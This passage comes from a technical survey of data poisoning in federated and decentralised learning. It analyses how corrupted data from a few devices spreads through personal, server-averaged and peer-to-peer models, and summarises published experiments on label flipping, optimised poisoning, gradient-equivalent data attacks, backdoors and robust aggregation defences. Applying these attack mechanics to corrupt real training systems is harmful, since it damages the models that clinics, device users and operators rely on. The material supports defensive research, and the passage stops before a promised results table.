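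For squared losses, matrix theory gives a sharper result. A band matrix has nonzero entries only near its diagonal, and I + αL is one if the network is a chain. Demko, Moss and Smith (1984), in *Decay rates for inverses of band matrices*, gave a new proof that the entries of the inverse of such a matrix decay exponentially with their distance from the diagonal. These entries are the weights with which one device's data enter another device's result. For a matrix like I + αL, the eigenvalues alone give a bound on the rate of decay. If K is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, the bound per edge is

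(√K − 1) / (√K + 1)

In a very long chain, K is 1 + 4α, and the formula gives exactly the r derived above. This agrees with Demko and colleagues' finding that some matrices attain the bound. They also extended the result to some sparse matrices without a band structure, which is needed for networks other than chains. For squared losses on any network, K is at most 1 + 2αd, where d is the largest total edge weight at any device. A device k edges away shifts by at most twice the corruption times the k-th power of the rate.

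The proof uses an idea similar to the one-edge rule. The kth power of I + αL has nonzero entries only between devices at most k edges apart. If a combination of powers up to the kth approximates the inverse well, the inverse's entries between devices farther apart must be small.

Later authors treated decay as a general property of optimisation problems. In *Locality in Network Optimization*, Rebeschini and Tatikonda (2015) measured how much the best solution at one place moves after a change at another. They showed that this sensitivity decays with distance when the problem is to send goods through a network at minimum cost. One can therefore recompute only the part of the solution near a change and accept a small error elsewhere. This suggests that an operator who has just cleaned a compromised device could retrain only the devices around it. In the long chain with α = 1, a corruption of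 10 shifts each model beyond the fifth neighbour on either side by less than 0.04.

Shin, Anitescu and Zavala (2021), in *Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Graph-Structured Nonlinear Programs*, proved exponential decay for a much wider class of problems, including those with curved objectives and constraints. Their result requires that the objective curves upwards at the solution in every direction the constraints leave open (the strong second-order sufficiency condition) and that the active constraints don't duplicate each other (the linear independence constraint qualification). Ordinary training has no constraints, so only the first condition matters. That condition concerns only one solution and its surroundings, so a large corruption could still push a neural network towards a different solution, and the decay result would not apply to that shift.

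The first condition fails when the local losses are flat, for example in a chain of ten devices with α = 1 where only the two end devices have data. If the attacker adds 10 to the data at one end, the shift falls linearly rather than exponentially, by 0.91 per device, from 9.09 at the compromised end to 0.91 at the other. When all ten devices had data, the shift at the far end was 0.0015.

Partly flat losses are common in practice. In a linear model with many parameters, the 1 that each device contributed to I in the equation is replaced by a matrix Qᵢ = XᵢᵀXᵢ/mᵢ, where Xᵢ is the table of features at device i, with one row per record. If the device has fewer records than parameters, some combinations of parameters have no effect on its local loss, and corruption in those combinations passes through the device unreduced. Devices with few records therefore do the least to weaken an attack,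 and they are also the ones that most need their neighbours' help.

Jung also bounds how much the solution across the whole network can change when an error is added to the labels. For linear models, the combined length of all the shifts is at most the size of the disturbance to the equation's right-hand side, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix on the left. In the chain of three, this eigenvalue is 1 for every α, so the bound is 10. The true length is 6.85 for α = 1. Jung shows that the smallest eigenvalue is positive if the network is connected and the devices' data, taken together, determine all the parameters. The shift is then limited even at a device with very few records. But the bound covers all devices together, so it doesn't show whether a neighbour of the compromised device shifts more than a device at the other end of the network.

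Decay can also be too slow to matter. Frommer, Schimmel and Schweitzer, in *Non-Toeplitz Decay Bounds for Inverses of Hermitian Positive Definite Tridiagonal Matrices*, note that the entries of the inverse decay away from the diagonal if K is not too large compared with the size of the matrix. The chain of ten with α = 100 does not meet this condition, because K is almost 400. The paper also criticises the usual bounds for giving every pair at the same distance the same value. These bounds ignore local differences, such as a device without data or a weak edge, which had large effects in the chain of three.

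### An experiment with related devices

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, tested whether an attacker can damage some devices' models by poisoning only other devices' data. Their system trained a separate linear model for each device and jointly learned a matrix that determined how strongly each pair of models influenced each other.

They used four collections of real data:

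- endoscopy images, divided among 6 clinics, with the task of recognising diseased tissue
- motion data from the phones of 30 people, with the task of telling sitting from other activities
- radar data from 29 regions, with the task of detecting landmines
- voice and other biomedical measurements from 42 patients with Parkinson's disease, with the task of predicting two symptom scores

In each case, the experimenters randomly chose half of the devices as targets. In the direct attack, they added poisoned data to the targets. In the indirect attack, they poisoned the same number of other devices and left the targets' data clean. The poisoned data amounted to 20 per cent of the clean data at each compromised device. The experimenters used an optimisation method to choose features for the poisoned data that would cause as much damage as possible at the targets. For comparison, they repeated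 the indirect attack with randomly chosen data. The table gives the average results at the targets over ten runs.

| Data | No attack | Random indirect | Optimised indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy (error, %) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 28.6 |
| Activity (error, %) | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 29.4 |
| Landmines (error, %) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 13.6 |
| Parkinson's, total score (RMSE) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 44.9 |
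| Parkinson's, motor score (RMSE) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 33.0 |

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is a typical size of the error in the predicted score.

The indirect attack did much less damage than the direct one, even though the attacker had poisoned every device outside the target group. The increase in error it caused was 22 per cent of the direct attack's on the landmine data and between 2 and 9 per cent on the other datasets. The increase for the endoscopy images was smaller than its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

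Sun and colleagues attribute the differences to the learned relationships. Targets and compromised devices were highly correlated in the landmine data but not in the Parkinson's data. The clinics were also only weakly related, and each could learn a good classifier without the others. This fits the theory, in which weak edges and sufficient local data both limit the shift. However, the evidence is not clear-cut, because the indirect attack raised the error by 66 per cent for the Parkinson's motor score and by 31 per cent for landmine detection, relative to the error without an attack. The landmine result stands out mainly because the direct attack was comparatively weak there. A better test would have varied the strength of the relationships while keeping the data the same.

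The experimenters also mixed the two attacks by choosing the compromised devices at random from the whole network, so that some were targets and others were not. On every dataset, the damage was between that of the direct and the indirect attack. On the landmine data, for example, the error was 9.6 per cent. When they varied the amount of poisoned data from 0 to 40 per cent, more poison generally caused more damage, but the classification errors stopped rising at about 10 per cent. They attribute this partly to their method, which maximised the loss on the targets' training data, while they measured the error on separate test data.

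The experiment shows that poisoned data can damage personal models on devices whose own data are clean, and that this damage can be far smaller than at the compromised devices. It doesn't test whether the damage shrinks with distance, because it records only whether a device was a target or compromised, not how many edges separated the targets from the compromised devices, and half of the devices were compromised in every run.

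*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* lists the experiment alongside other early work on poisoning in federated learning, including label flipping by groups of colluding devices and direct manipulation of the parameters they send. Most of that work studied attacks on a single shared model.

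## A central server: every device is affected in the next round

In a server-based system, any two clients are two edges apart, and one round covers both edges. If one client trains on corrupted data, every client that trains in the next round therefore starts from a changed model. The number of clients affects the size of this change but not its timing. An attack at one end of a chain of 1,000 devices takes 999 steps to reach the other end, whereas a server with 1,000 clients passes it on to all of them in the next round.

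### One corrupted client among 1,000

Suppose 1,000 clients share a single parameter w, and client i has one data value yᵢ and the loss (w − yᵢ)². In every round, each client starts from the server's w and takes local steps until it is halfway to its own yᵢ. The server averages the results with equal weight, so w moves halfway to the average of all the data in each round and converges to that average.

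An attacker now adds 10 to one client's data. This raises the average by 10/1,000, so the shared model eventually shifts by 0.01. The shift is 0.005 after one round, 0.0075 after two and 0.00875 after three. This is the very strong coupling case from the previous section, in which every device, including the compromised client, has an equal share of the total shift.

If the attacker corrupts several clients in the same way, the shift is 10 times the share of compromised clients. An attacker therefore needs more devices to do the same damage to a larger system. For example, a shift of 0.1 requires 10 compromised clients in a system of 1,000, but 100,000 in a system of ten million.

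These figures assume equal weights, but the original version of FedAvg weights each client by its number of records. If the compromised client has 100 times as many records as each of the others, and all of its records are 10 too high, the shared model shifts by 1,000/1,099, or 0.91. The shift also grows with the size of the corruption. With equal weights, a reading that is 10,000 too high shifts the shared model by 10, even though the other 999 clients are clean.

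### Drawing a few clients per round

A server with many clients usually draws only some of them in each round. Suppose the attacker has compromised 10 of 1,000 clients and the server draws 50 at random. The probability that it draws none of the ten is

(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60

so about 40 per cent of rounds include at least one compromised client. The first arrival is now a matter of chance. On average, the server first draws one of the ten in round 2.5. If the attacker has compromised only one client, the chance is 5 per cent per round and the average wait is 20 rounds.

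Sampling delays the attack but doesn't weaken it on average. When the server draws a compromised client, that client counts for 1/50 of the average instead of 1/1,000, which makes up for the rounds it misses. If each of the ten compromised clients adds 10 to its data, the shift fluctuates around 0.1, the same value as if all 1,000 clients took part in every round. With the halfway steps above, its standard deviation is about 0.08. The damage to the final model therefore depends a good deal on which clients the server drew in the last few rounds.

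The fluctuations are much larger if the server draws very few clients. If 5 of 50 clients are compromised and the server draws 5 at random, the chance of including at least one compromised client is 42 per cent, almost the same as before. But each compromised client drawn now makes up a fifth of the average.

### Label flipping with fifty clients

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) used these numbers in an early set of experiments, reported in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They trained image classifiers with 50 clients, and the server drew 5 of them in each of 200 rounds. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Each has ten classes. They divided the images at random, so all clients had similar data, and the server took a plain average.

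In one experiment, the compromised clients relabelled all their images of dogs as cats. The damage is easiest to see in the recall for dogs, the share of dog images that the model classifies correctly. The table gives the average drop in recall over ten runs, in percentage points.

| Share of compromised clients | Loss of recall for dogs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
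| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |
| 50% | 69.2 |

With 40 per cent of clients compromised, the model no longer recognised any dogs. Its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent, because dogs are a tenth of the test images and the attack made the model better at recognising cats. Accuracy on the other eight classes hardly changed. An operator who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss such an attack.

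Raising the share of compromised clients from 10 to 40 per cent caused almost nine times the loss, whereas the shift in the one-number model grew only in proportion to the share. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a gradual change in the parameters can have little effect until the wrong label scores higher than the right one. Sampling probably adds to this, because with five clients per round, compromised clients are in the majority in about 0.5 per cent of rounds when they make up 10 per cent of the total, but in 31 per cent of rounds when they make up 40 per cent.

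Tolpegin and colleagues also varied the timing of the attack, with 10 per cent of clients compromised. When the compromised clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall fell during those rounds and recovered soon afterwards. By the end of training, it was about the same as without an attack, although a few runs on CIFAR-10 needed 50 to 100 extra rounds. Enough clean training overwrote the earlier updates, so the server didn't have to remove them as it does in FedTrident. Similarly, each clean round in the one-number model halves the remaining shift.

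Attacks that began in round 75 were more harmful because they left no time for recovery. Recall rose and fell sharply from round to round, depending on how many compromised clients the server selected. It could fall by 40 to 60 points when the server selected three or four more than in the previous round, and could rise again when the number dropped by a similar amount. If the last round included at least one compromised client, final recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it included none. An operator could reduce this risk by comparing the models from several late rounds before choosing one to release.

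Real systems don't draw clients entirely at random either. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. In the experiments, compromised clients did more damage when they were available more often than honest ones. Recall fell by more than 20 points in some cases where at least 10 per cent of clients were compromised. When the share was smaller, higher availability made little difference because there were too few compromised clients to fill the draws.

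The server has an advantage over a device in a chain because it can compare the updates of many clients. Tolpegin and colleagues compared the parts of the updates that feed into the model's output for the attacked class. Compromised clients formed a separate group even when they made up only 2 per cent of the total. However, all clients in these experiments had similar data. When honest clients' data differs a lot, it is harder to tell an unusual client from a compromised one.

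### How many clients an attacker can realistically compromise

In a network of 50 clients, an attacker needs to compromise only five to reach 10 per cent. Gboard has about a billion installations, so the same share would require a hundred million phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker who can only change data could realistically compromise at most 0.1 per cent of the clients in a large system. They put the limit for model poisoning at 0.01 per cent, because the attacker has to break into each device and keep control of it. They based these limits on surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not on records of actual attacks.

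The experiments tested untargeted attacks on three datasets split among clients: FEMNIST (handwritten characters, 34,000 clients), Purchase (shopping records, 5,000 clients) and CIFAR-10 (images, 1,000 clients). The server drew 25 or 50 clients per round and took a plain average of their updates. With 0.1 per cent of clients compromised, data poisoning lowered accuracy as follows:

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning at 0.1% of clients |
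|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% |

The FEMNIST figure is uncertain because the loss is about 5 points in the paper's detailed results. In those tests, each compromised client had 20,000 mislabelled records, while an ordinary client had about 20. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited the poisoned data to 100 times the ordinary amount, the losses were negligible. A client with more records takes more training steps per round and can therefore send a larger update, even if the server weights all clients equally. Capping the number of records per client is therefore an effective defence with little overhead.

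Clipping whole updates to a maximum length also worked well. With this or another robust rule, the attacks reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1 per cent of clients compromised.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of large systems to sampling, since many rounds include no compromised client. On FEMNIST, 34 of the 34,000 clients were compromised and the server drew 50 per round, so only about one round in twenty included any of them. But in their own tests, drawing more or fewer clients per round had no noticeable effect on data poisoning, because, they explain, the expected share of compromised clients stays the same. The small share of compromised clients therefore explains the robustness better than sampling does.

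They also simulated 50 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, that all take part in every round. The attacker controls only some of their customers or patients, who supply corrupted records. Data poisoning had no effect, whether the compromised customers were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. Dilution would lead us to expect this. If 50 banks each have 50 customers with equally many records, and 50 of the 2,500 customers are compromised, corrupted data could make up 2 per cent of the records at every bank or all of the records at one bank. Either way, it has a weight of about 2 per cent in the average.

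These findings don't really conflict with those of Tolpegin and colleagues, who found no loss of recall for dogs when one client in 50 was compromised. Serious damage began when a much higher share of clients was compromised. But in a small network of hospitals or weather stations that does its own training, a few compromised devices can easily make up 10 per cent of the total.

The reassuring results also concern only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even in systems with modern defences. Average accuracy can also hide serious damage to a few clients. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) report in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* that clients whose data closely resemble those of compromised clients run a higher risk of backdoor infection, although their attacker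 controls whole clients and not only the data. Even when all clients receive the same parameters, the harm depends on how each client uses them, so a client that never needs to classify dogs is not harmed when the model mistakes dogs for cats.

### When changing data is as powerful as changing parameters

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some systems, an attacker who can change only data can achieve the same result as one who can send any parameters. The second attacker seems much more powerful because, under a plain average, they can ruin the model with a single large message.

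In these systems, each user n has a personal model θₙ, and the server keeps a global model ρ. Training minimises the sum of all local losses plus a penalty for each user, such as λ‖ρ − θₙ‖², that keeps the personal model close to the global one. In each round, users adjust their personal models and send the server the gradient of their penalty, which gives the direction and strength of each user's pull on ρ. The server adds up these gradients and uses the sum to update ρ.

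The one-number model illustrates the equivalence. Suppose there are 1,000 users with the loss (θₙ − yₙ)² and λ = 1. One is an attacker who wants ρ to settle at 1, and the other 999 are honest and have the data value 0. When ρ is 1, each honest user's model settles at 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1, and the gradient of its penalty is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The honest gradients add up to 999, so the attacker has to contribute −999 to keep ρ at 1. The attacker can do this in three ways.

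- In a gradient attack, the attacker simply sends −999.
- In a model attack, the attacker fixes their personal model at 500.5, and the training rule then gives a gradient of 2 × (1 − 500.5) = −999.
- In data poisoning, the attacker sets their data value to 1,000. Their personal model settles halfway between 1,000 and 1, which is again 500.5.

The general proof makes the same two conversions, from a gradient attack to a model attack and from there to data. It shows that if a gradient attack can make the global model converge to some target, then corrupted data can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. This requires several assumptions:

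- The local losses are convex, and the server's learning rate is constant.
- The gradients that the attacker sends settle down to a limit.
- Any user who supplies enough honest data obtains a personal model as close as they like to the one that generated the data, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning, after a standard theory of how much data learning requires.

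Under the last assumption, the attacker can choose a personal model and then generate enough data to produce it. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the loss combines errors across records. If it adds them up, a user with m readings of 500.5 gets a personal model of (500.5m + 1)/(m + 1) in the example, which approaches 500.5 as m grows. If it averages them, the model stays at about 251 however many readings of 500.5 the user adds. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet the assumption when the loss adds up the errors.

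Deep neural networks generally don't meet this requirement, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. The theory still applies approximately if training changes only the last layer and the attacker can create inputs that produce the required internal representation.

An attacker can need very little data. In an experiment with handwritten digits, ten honest users had 6,000 images each and the attacker had 2,000. The attacker made the global model label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. However, these 2,000 images contained values that no real picture can have, and the attack needed many more images when they were valid. In linear regression, a single data point is enough in theory, but its magnitude has to grow with the number of users, so an ordinary check for outliers would catch it in a large system.

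Farhadkhani and colleagues also found a simple way to limit gradient attacks by using the distance between ρ and θₙ as the penalty instead of the squared distance. No user can then pull on the global model with a force greater than λ, however extreme their personal model is. In another experiment with digits, a gradient attack that took control of the global model under the squared penalty failed under the unsquared one.

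Researchers disagree about how serious a threat poisoning is. Some argue that fake accounts are easy to create on web platforms, citing Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion of them in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep fake clients out, and say that one who can't should fix that before using federated learning. The two sides disagree mostly about whether an operator can check that each client is a real and separate device, which is easier with weather stations than with social media accounts.

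### What no server can rule out

The equivalence also means that the known limits on defences against gradient attacks apply to data poisoning. No method can give a useful guarantee if half or more of the users are compromised. Even if only a few are, no method can guarantee an error smaller than F/(N − F) times the largest difference between honest users, where F is the number of compromised users and N is the total number of users.

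For example, suppose 90 of 100 users report the value 0 and the other 10 report 10. The server knows that 10 users are compromised but not which ones. If they are the ten who report 10, all honest users report 0, and the server should answer 0. But the compromised users could equally be ten of those who report 0. The honest average would then be 100/90, or 1.11, and the answer 0 would be wrong by 1.11. This error is 10/90 of the difference between 0 and 10, which matches the formula. The server receives the same data in both cases, so a more sophisticated method wouldn't help. Clean devices that filter their neighbours' messages themselves face the same problem, with fewer messages to compare.

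Data poisoning may still harm a model's performance on new data less than arbitrary messages do. In earlier experiments, models did worse on new data when attackers could send arbitrary messages than when they could only corrupt data, although the theoretical guarantees for the training loss were similar. To explain this, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. A model that reacts strongly to single examples is likely to do worse on new data than on its training data.

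For convex losses and a robust rule that averages the most consistent group of gradients, Boudou and colleagues found that data poisoning at f of n clients adds instability proportional to f/(n − f). If the compromised clients can send arbitrary messages, the added instability grows at least as fast as √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third of the clients are compromised. With 40 of 100 clients compromised, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41, and with 49 they are 0.96 and 4.95. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the growth is meaningful. For shares below a third, they have no strong lower bound for arbitrary messages, so the gap between the two kinds of attack is unproven for the shares an operator is likely to face.

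This result is compatible with the equivalence. Farhadkhani and colleagues keep the honest users' data fixed and look for corrupted data that lead to the attacker's target, whereas stability is measured by comparing two runs whose honest data differ slightly. An attacker who sends arbitrary messages can watch the training and react to that difference, but an attacker who corrupts data must choose the data beforehand, so they are the same in both runs. Boudou and colleagues also assume that the loss gradient has a maximum length, which limits what an attacker can do with corrupted data but not with arbitrary messages.

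### When the plain mean beats a robust rule

A robust rule may discard honest clients whose data are unusual. Suppose there are ten clients, one of them compromised, and the server must estimate the average of the nine clean values. The table compares the mean of all ten values with the median and the trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values.

| Clean values | Compromised value | Clean average | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
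|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six 0s, three 10s | 0 | 3.33 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Six 0s, three 10s | 1,000 | 3.33 | 103 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Nine 3s | 10 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Nine 3s | 1,000 | 3 | 102.7 | 3 | 3 |

The mean is closest only in the top row, where the clean clients' values differ a lot and the compromised value is no more extreme than theirs. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that corrupted labels often create this situation.

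Their argument is that a wrong label can change a client's gradient only by a limited amount. They prove this for softmax regression, a linear classifier that gives each class a probability. For one record, the part of the gradient that belongs to a class is

(predicted probability − 1 if the record has this label, or − 0 if not) × features

The bracket lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label is, so a compromised client's gradient can't be arbitrarily large unless the attacker changes the features.

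Let δ be the share of compromised clients, and let ξ be the largest distance between a clean client's gradient and the average gradient of the clean clients. Let A be the largest distance between a compromised client's gradient and that same average. Peng and colleagues measure the error by the squared length of the clean average, which is zero at an optimum of the clean clients' combined loss. After long training, the guaranteed limit on this error is proportional to δ²A² for the plain mean and to ρ²ξ² for a robust rule, where ρ is now a constant that describes the rule. ρ is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) or 1, whichever is smaller.

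The limit for the mean depends on how extreme the compromised clients are (A), while the limit for a robust rule depends on how much the clean clients differ (ξ). If each clean client has records from only one class and no two share a class, A and ξ are of similar size. The trimmed mean's limit is then larger than the mean's by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², ignoring constants. This factor is 1.6 with 10 per cent of clients compromised and 25 with 40 per cent. These are upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that the trimmed mean does worse in a given case. However, Peng and colleagues show that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than δ²ξ² in this situation, and the mean achieves this rate.

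The experiments testing this prediction used ten clients, one of which had flipped labels, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When the data was divided evenly, most methods did well, but with softmax regression the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. When the clients' data differed moderately, the mean was among the best methods for CIFAR-10 but not for softmax regression on the digits. When each client had a single class, the mean was the most accurate in every experiment. All methods were less accurate in that case, probably in part because the compromised client had the only examples of its class, which left none correctly labelled.

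Contrary to the paper's title, softmax regression on evenly divided data shows that the mean isn't generally more robust, even against corrupted labels. Robust rules do better when clean clients resemble each other, because a corrupted client then stands out.

The mean did well in these experiments, but in the attack by Farhadkhani and colleagues, a single user could move the global model anywhere, even though their squared penalty made it the plain average of the personal models. Their attacker could choose both features and labels and supply as many records as necessary, and the loss summed the errors on all of them. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the attacker could change only the labels, all clients had equally many records, and the loss averaged the errors. These conditions limit the effect of corrupted data on the average, so the mean can tolerate such data without discarding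 unusual clean clients. An operator can bring a real system closer to these conditions by capping the number of records per client and rejecting features outside a plausible range, if the devices themselves enforce the checks.

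## Peer-to-peer averaging with corrupted data

A server combines the parameters of all participating clients in a single round. Devices without a server can only average with their neighbours, so they need many rounds to spread a change evenly. Until then, models on devices near a compromised one change much more than models on devices far away. If all devices are training one shared model, most of this difference eventually disappears.

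### Following a shift through the mixing matrix

In each round of decentralised averaging, every device updates its parameters by training on its own data, then averages them with the parameters its neighbours have just sent. The entry Wᵢⱼ of the mixing matrix W is the weight that device i gives to device j. If v lists the devices' parameters after training, Wv lists them after averaging.

Suppose device j trains on corrupted data in one round only, which shifts its parameter by s. After the first exchange, device i has a shift of Wᵢⱼs, and after the second it has (W²)ᵢⱼs. To get (W²)ᵢⱼ, multiply the weights along each two-step route from j to i, including routes that stay at a device for a step, and add the products. After t exchanges, device i has a fraction (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ of the original shift. These fractions don't account for later training on clean data, which may pull the parameters back.

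In this example, 16 devices form a ring, and each gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. The table shows what percentage of a one-off shift different devices have.

| Exchanges | Compromised device | 4 edges away | 8 edges away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.46 | 1.23 | 0 |
| 8 | 16.87 | 4.05 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 12.07 | 5.86 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 8.62 | 6.24 | 3.90 |
| 64 | 6.70 | 6.25 | 5.80 |
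| Limit | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The attack reaches the farthest device after eight exchanges. Only two routes are short enough, one in each direction around the ring, and each carries (1/3)⁸ of the shift, so the device receives 2/6,561 of it, or 0.03 per cent. Its final share is 1/16, about 200 times as much. It reaches half of that share after 27 exchanges and comes within 1 per cent of it after 102.

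Zhu and colleagues measure influence at the moment it arrives, so the exponential decay they derived describes the 0.03 per cent. The decay doesn't imply that distant devices remain less affected.

The final shares are equal because the columns of this matrix, as well as the rows, add up to 1, so an exchange never changes the total shift. If only the rows add up to 1, the shift still evens out across the network, but its final size depends on where it started. Suppose three devices in a chain each take the plain average of their own and their neighbours' parameters. A one-off shift of 7 at the middle device eventually shifts all three by 3, while the same shift at an end device shifts all three by 2. The middle device has more influence because both of the others average with it. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) show in *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices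 in Decentralized Learning* how designers can choose these long-run weights deliberately, for example to give more influence to devices with more data. Each device only needs to send its neighbours its intended weight and its number of links.

### The spectral gap

How fast a shift evens out depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvector is a pattern of shifts that averaging only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Any starting pattern on the ring is a sum of eigenvectors. The eigenvector in which all devices have the same shift has an eigenvalue of 1, so averaging leaves it unchanged, while the other eigenvectors shrink.

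The slowest pattern to shrink on the ring is a smooth wave, positive on one half and negative on the other. Neighbours have almost the same values, so averaging them changes little. The wave's eigenvalue is (1 + 2 cos 22.5°)/3, or 0.949. The spectral gap is 1 minus the size of the second largest eigenvalue, here 0.051. Once the patterns that shrink faster have faded, the remaining unevenness shrinks by about 5 per cent per exchange and halves about every 13 exchanges.

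In a ring of 32 devices, the farthest device is 16 edges away, so the shift takes twice as long to reach it as in a ring of 16. The spectral gap is only 0.013, so the unevenness in the shift across devices takes about 54 exchanges to halve. Doubling the size of a large ring doubles the time the shift takes to reach the farthest device but quadruples the time it takes to even out.

Many convergence guarantees for decentralised training depend on the network's spectral gap, with a larger gap implying faster training. *Beyond spectral gap* (Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi, 2022) tested this by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 32 devices, no attack, and data drawn from the same distribution on every device. It tried many learning rates for each network and compared the training loss after 2,500 steps. A star-shaped network trained more slowly than a ring and didn't tolerate large learning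 rates, although its gap of 0.031 is more than twice the ring's. In a simplified problem, larger rings trained faster up to a point, even though the gap approaches zero as a ring grows.

The gap describes how quickly the last differences between distant devices disappear, but every training step adds new differences, and the next few exchanges matter most for reducing these. Vogels and colleagues therefore propose another measure, the effective number of neighbours. It is the factor by which averaging reduces the variance of the noise that accumulates when every device adds random noise to its parameters in each step and older noise gradually fades. With the fading rate they fitted to the CIFAR-10 results, the effective number of neighbours is about 9 for the ring and just over 2 for the star. A device at the rim of this star gives its own parameters a weight of 31/32 in each exchange, so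 averaging with the others does little to reduce its noise in the short run.

Liu and colleagues give another reason not to rely on the gap alone. When devices have unequal weights in the training objective, a mixing matrix with a smaller gap can speed up convergence.

In an attack, the gap still helps estimate when distant devices will be about as badly affected as near ones, but it is a poor guide to the damage near the compromised device in the first few rounds.

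### Why distance stops mattering

Now suppose that the data at one device on the ring of 16 are permanently 10 too high. In each round, every device moves its parameter a fraction η of the way towards its own data value and then averages as before. η is the learning rate. The final shifts are:

| η | Compromised device | 8 edges away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
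| Approaching 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The shifts of all 16 devices add up to 10 in every row. With a high learning rate, training restores the differences between devices almost as fast as averaging removes them, so the shift decays with distance, as it does for personal models. With a low learning rate, averaging evens out each small change before training on local data can build up a difference. As the learning rate approaches zero, every device's shift approaches 10/16, the same amount as with a server. The shift also takes longer to develop at low learning rates. With η = 0.001, the average shift needs about 700 rounds to reach half its final value.

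Shared and personal models are therefore less different than they sound. *Beyond spectral gap (extended)* (Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi, 2023) shows that if devices have different data and a constant learning rate, their models generally don't agree completely even at the end. The final state approaches the optimum of the shared model only as the learning rate shrinks. In the version the paper studies, where devices train and average at the same time, the final state of the one-number model satisfies the equation for personal models, (I + αL)w = y, with α = 1/η. The effect of corrupted data on a shared model has no lasting decay with distance because a shared model corresponds to extremely strong coupling.

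The shift stays small only if training on clean data counteracts it. If clean data have no effect on some parameter and the compromised device pushes it up by 1 in every round, the average shift grows by 1/16 per round. After 1,000 rounds, the parameter has shifted by about 65.5 on the compromised device and about 60.5 on the farthest device. The difference between the two never exceeds 5. In real training, the pushes weaken as the compromised device's model learns the corrupted examples, but by then the clean devices' models have almost the same parameters and have learned those examples too.

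Averaging usually works better against label poisoning, because clean devices have correctly labelled examples of the same kind. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, found that the learning error under plain weighted averaging doesn't depend on the shape of the network. In their introductory experiment, ten devices each had images of a single digit, and one of them changed its label b to 9 − b. Weighted averaging remained accurate on two very different networks, which supports the idea that averaging dilutes corruption across the whole network. However, the researchers measured the accuracy of the average of all clean models, which can hide poor models at individual devices. They also note that label poisoning is far from the worst possible attack.

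### Bad data on fifty devices

Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, studied how the location of bad data affects its impact. They simulated 50 devices in networks that grow one device at a time. Each new device links to one existing device, and devices with more links are more likely to be picked. This produces a few well-connected hubs and many devices with a single neighbour. For comparison, they also trained one model using a server that included all 50 devices in every round, and another on all the data in one place.

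The task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. The experimenters used a generative model to make pictures of 9s look like 4s but kept the label 9. At a strength of 0.5, this had little effect. At 0.95, the pictures were almost indistinguishable from 4s, so the corruption was close to flipping labels. The share of corrupted 9s in the whole network ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

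The experiments used two distributions of the corrupted images. In the spread-out case, the most central devices had only corrupted 9s and the rest had only clean ones. When 90 per cent of the 9s were corrupted, 45 of the 50 devices had corrupted 9s. In the concentrated case, the most central device had all the corrupted 9s, and the other 49 had equal shares of the clean ones. In both cases, every device had an equal share of the images of the other digits.

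The table gives the F1 scores for 4s and 9s in the best round when 90 per cent of the 9s were corrupted at a strength of 0.95. The F1 score for 4s combines the share of real 4s that the model identifies with the share of its "4" answers that are correct, and the score for 9s is calculated the same way. Without corruption, every score was at least 0.976.

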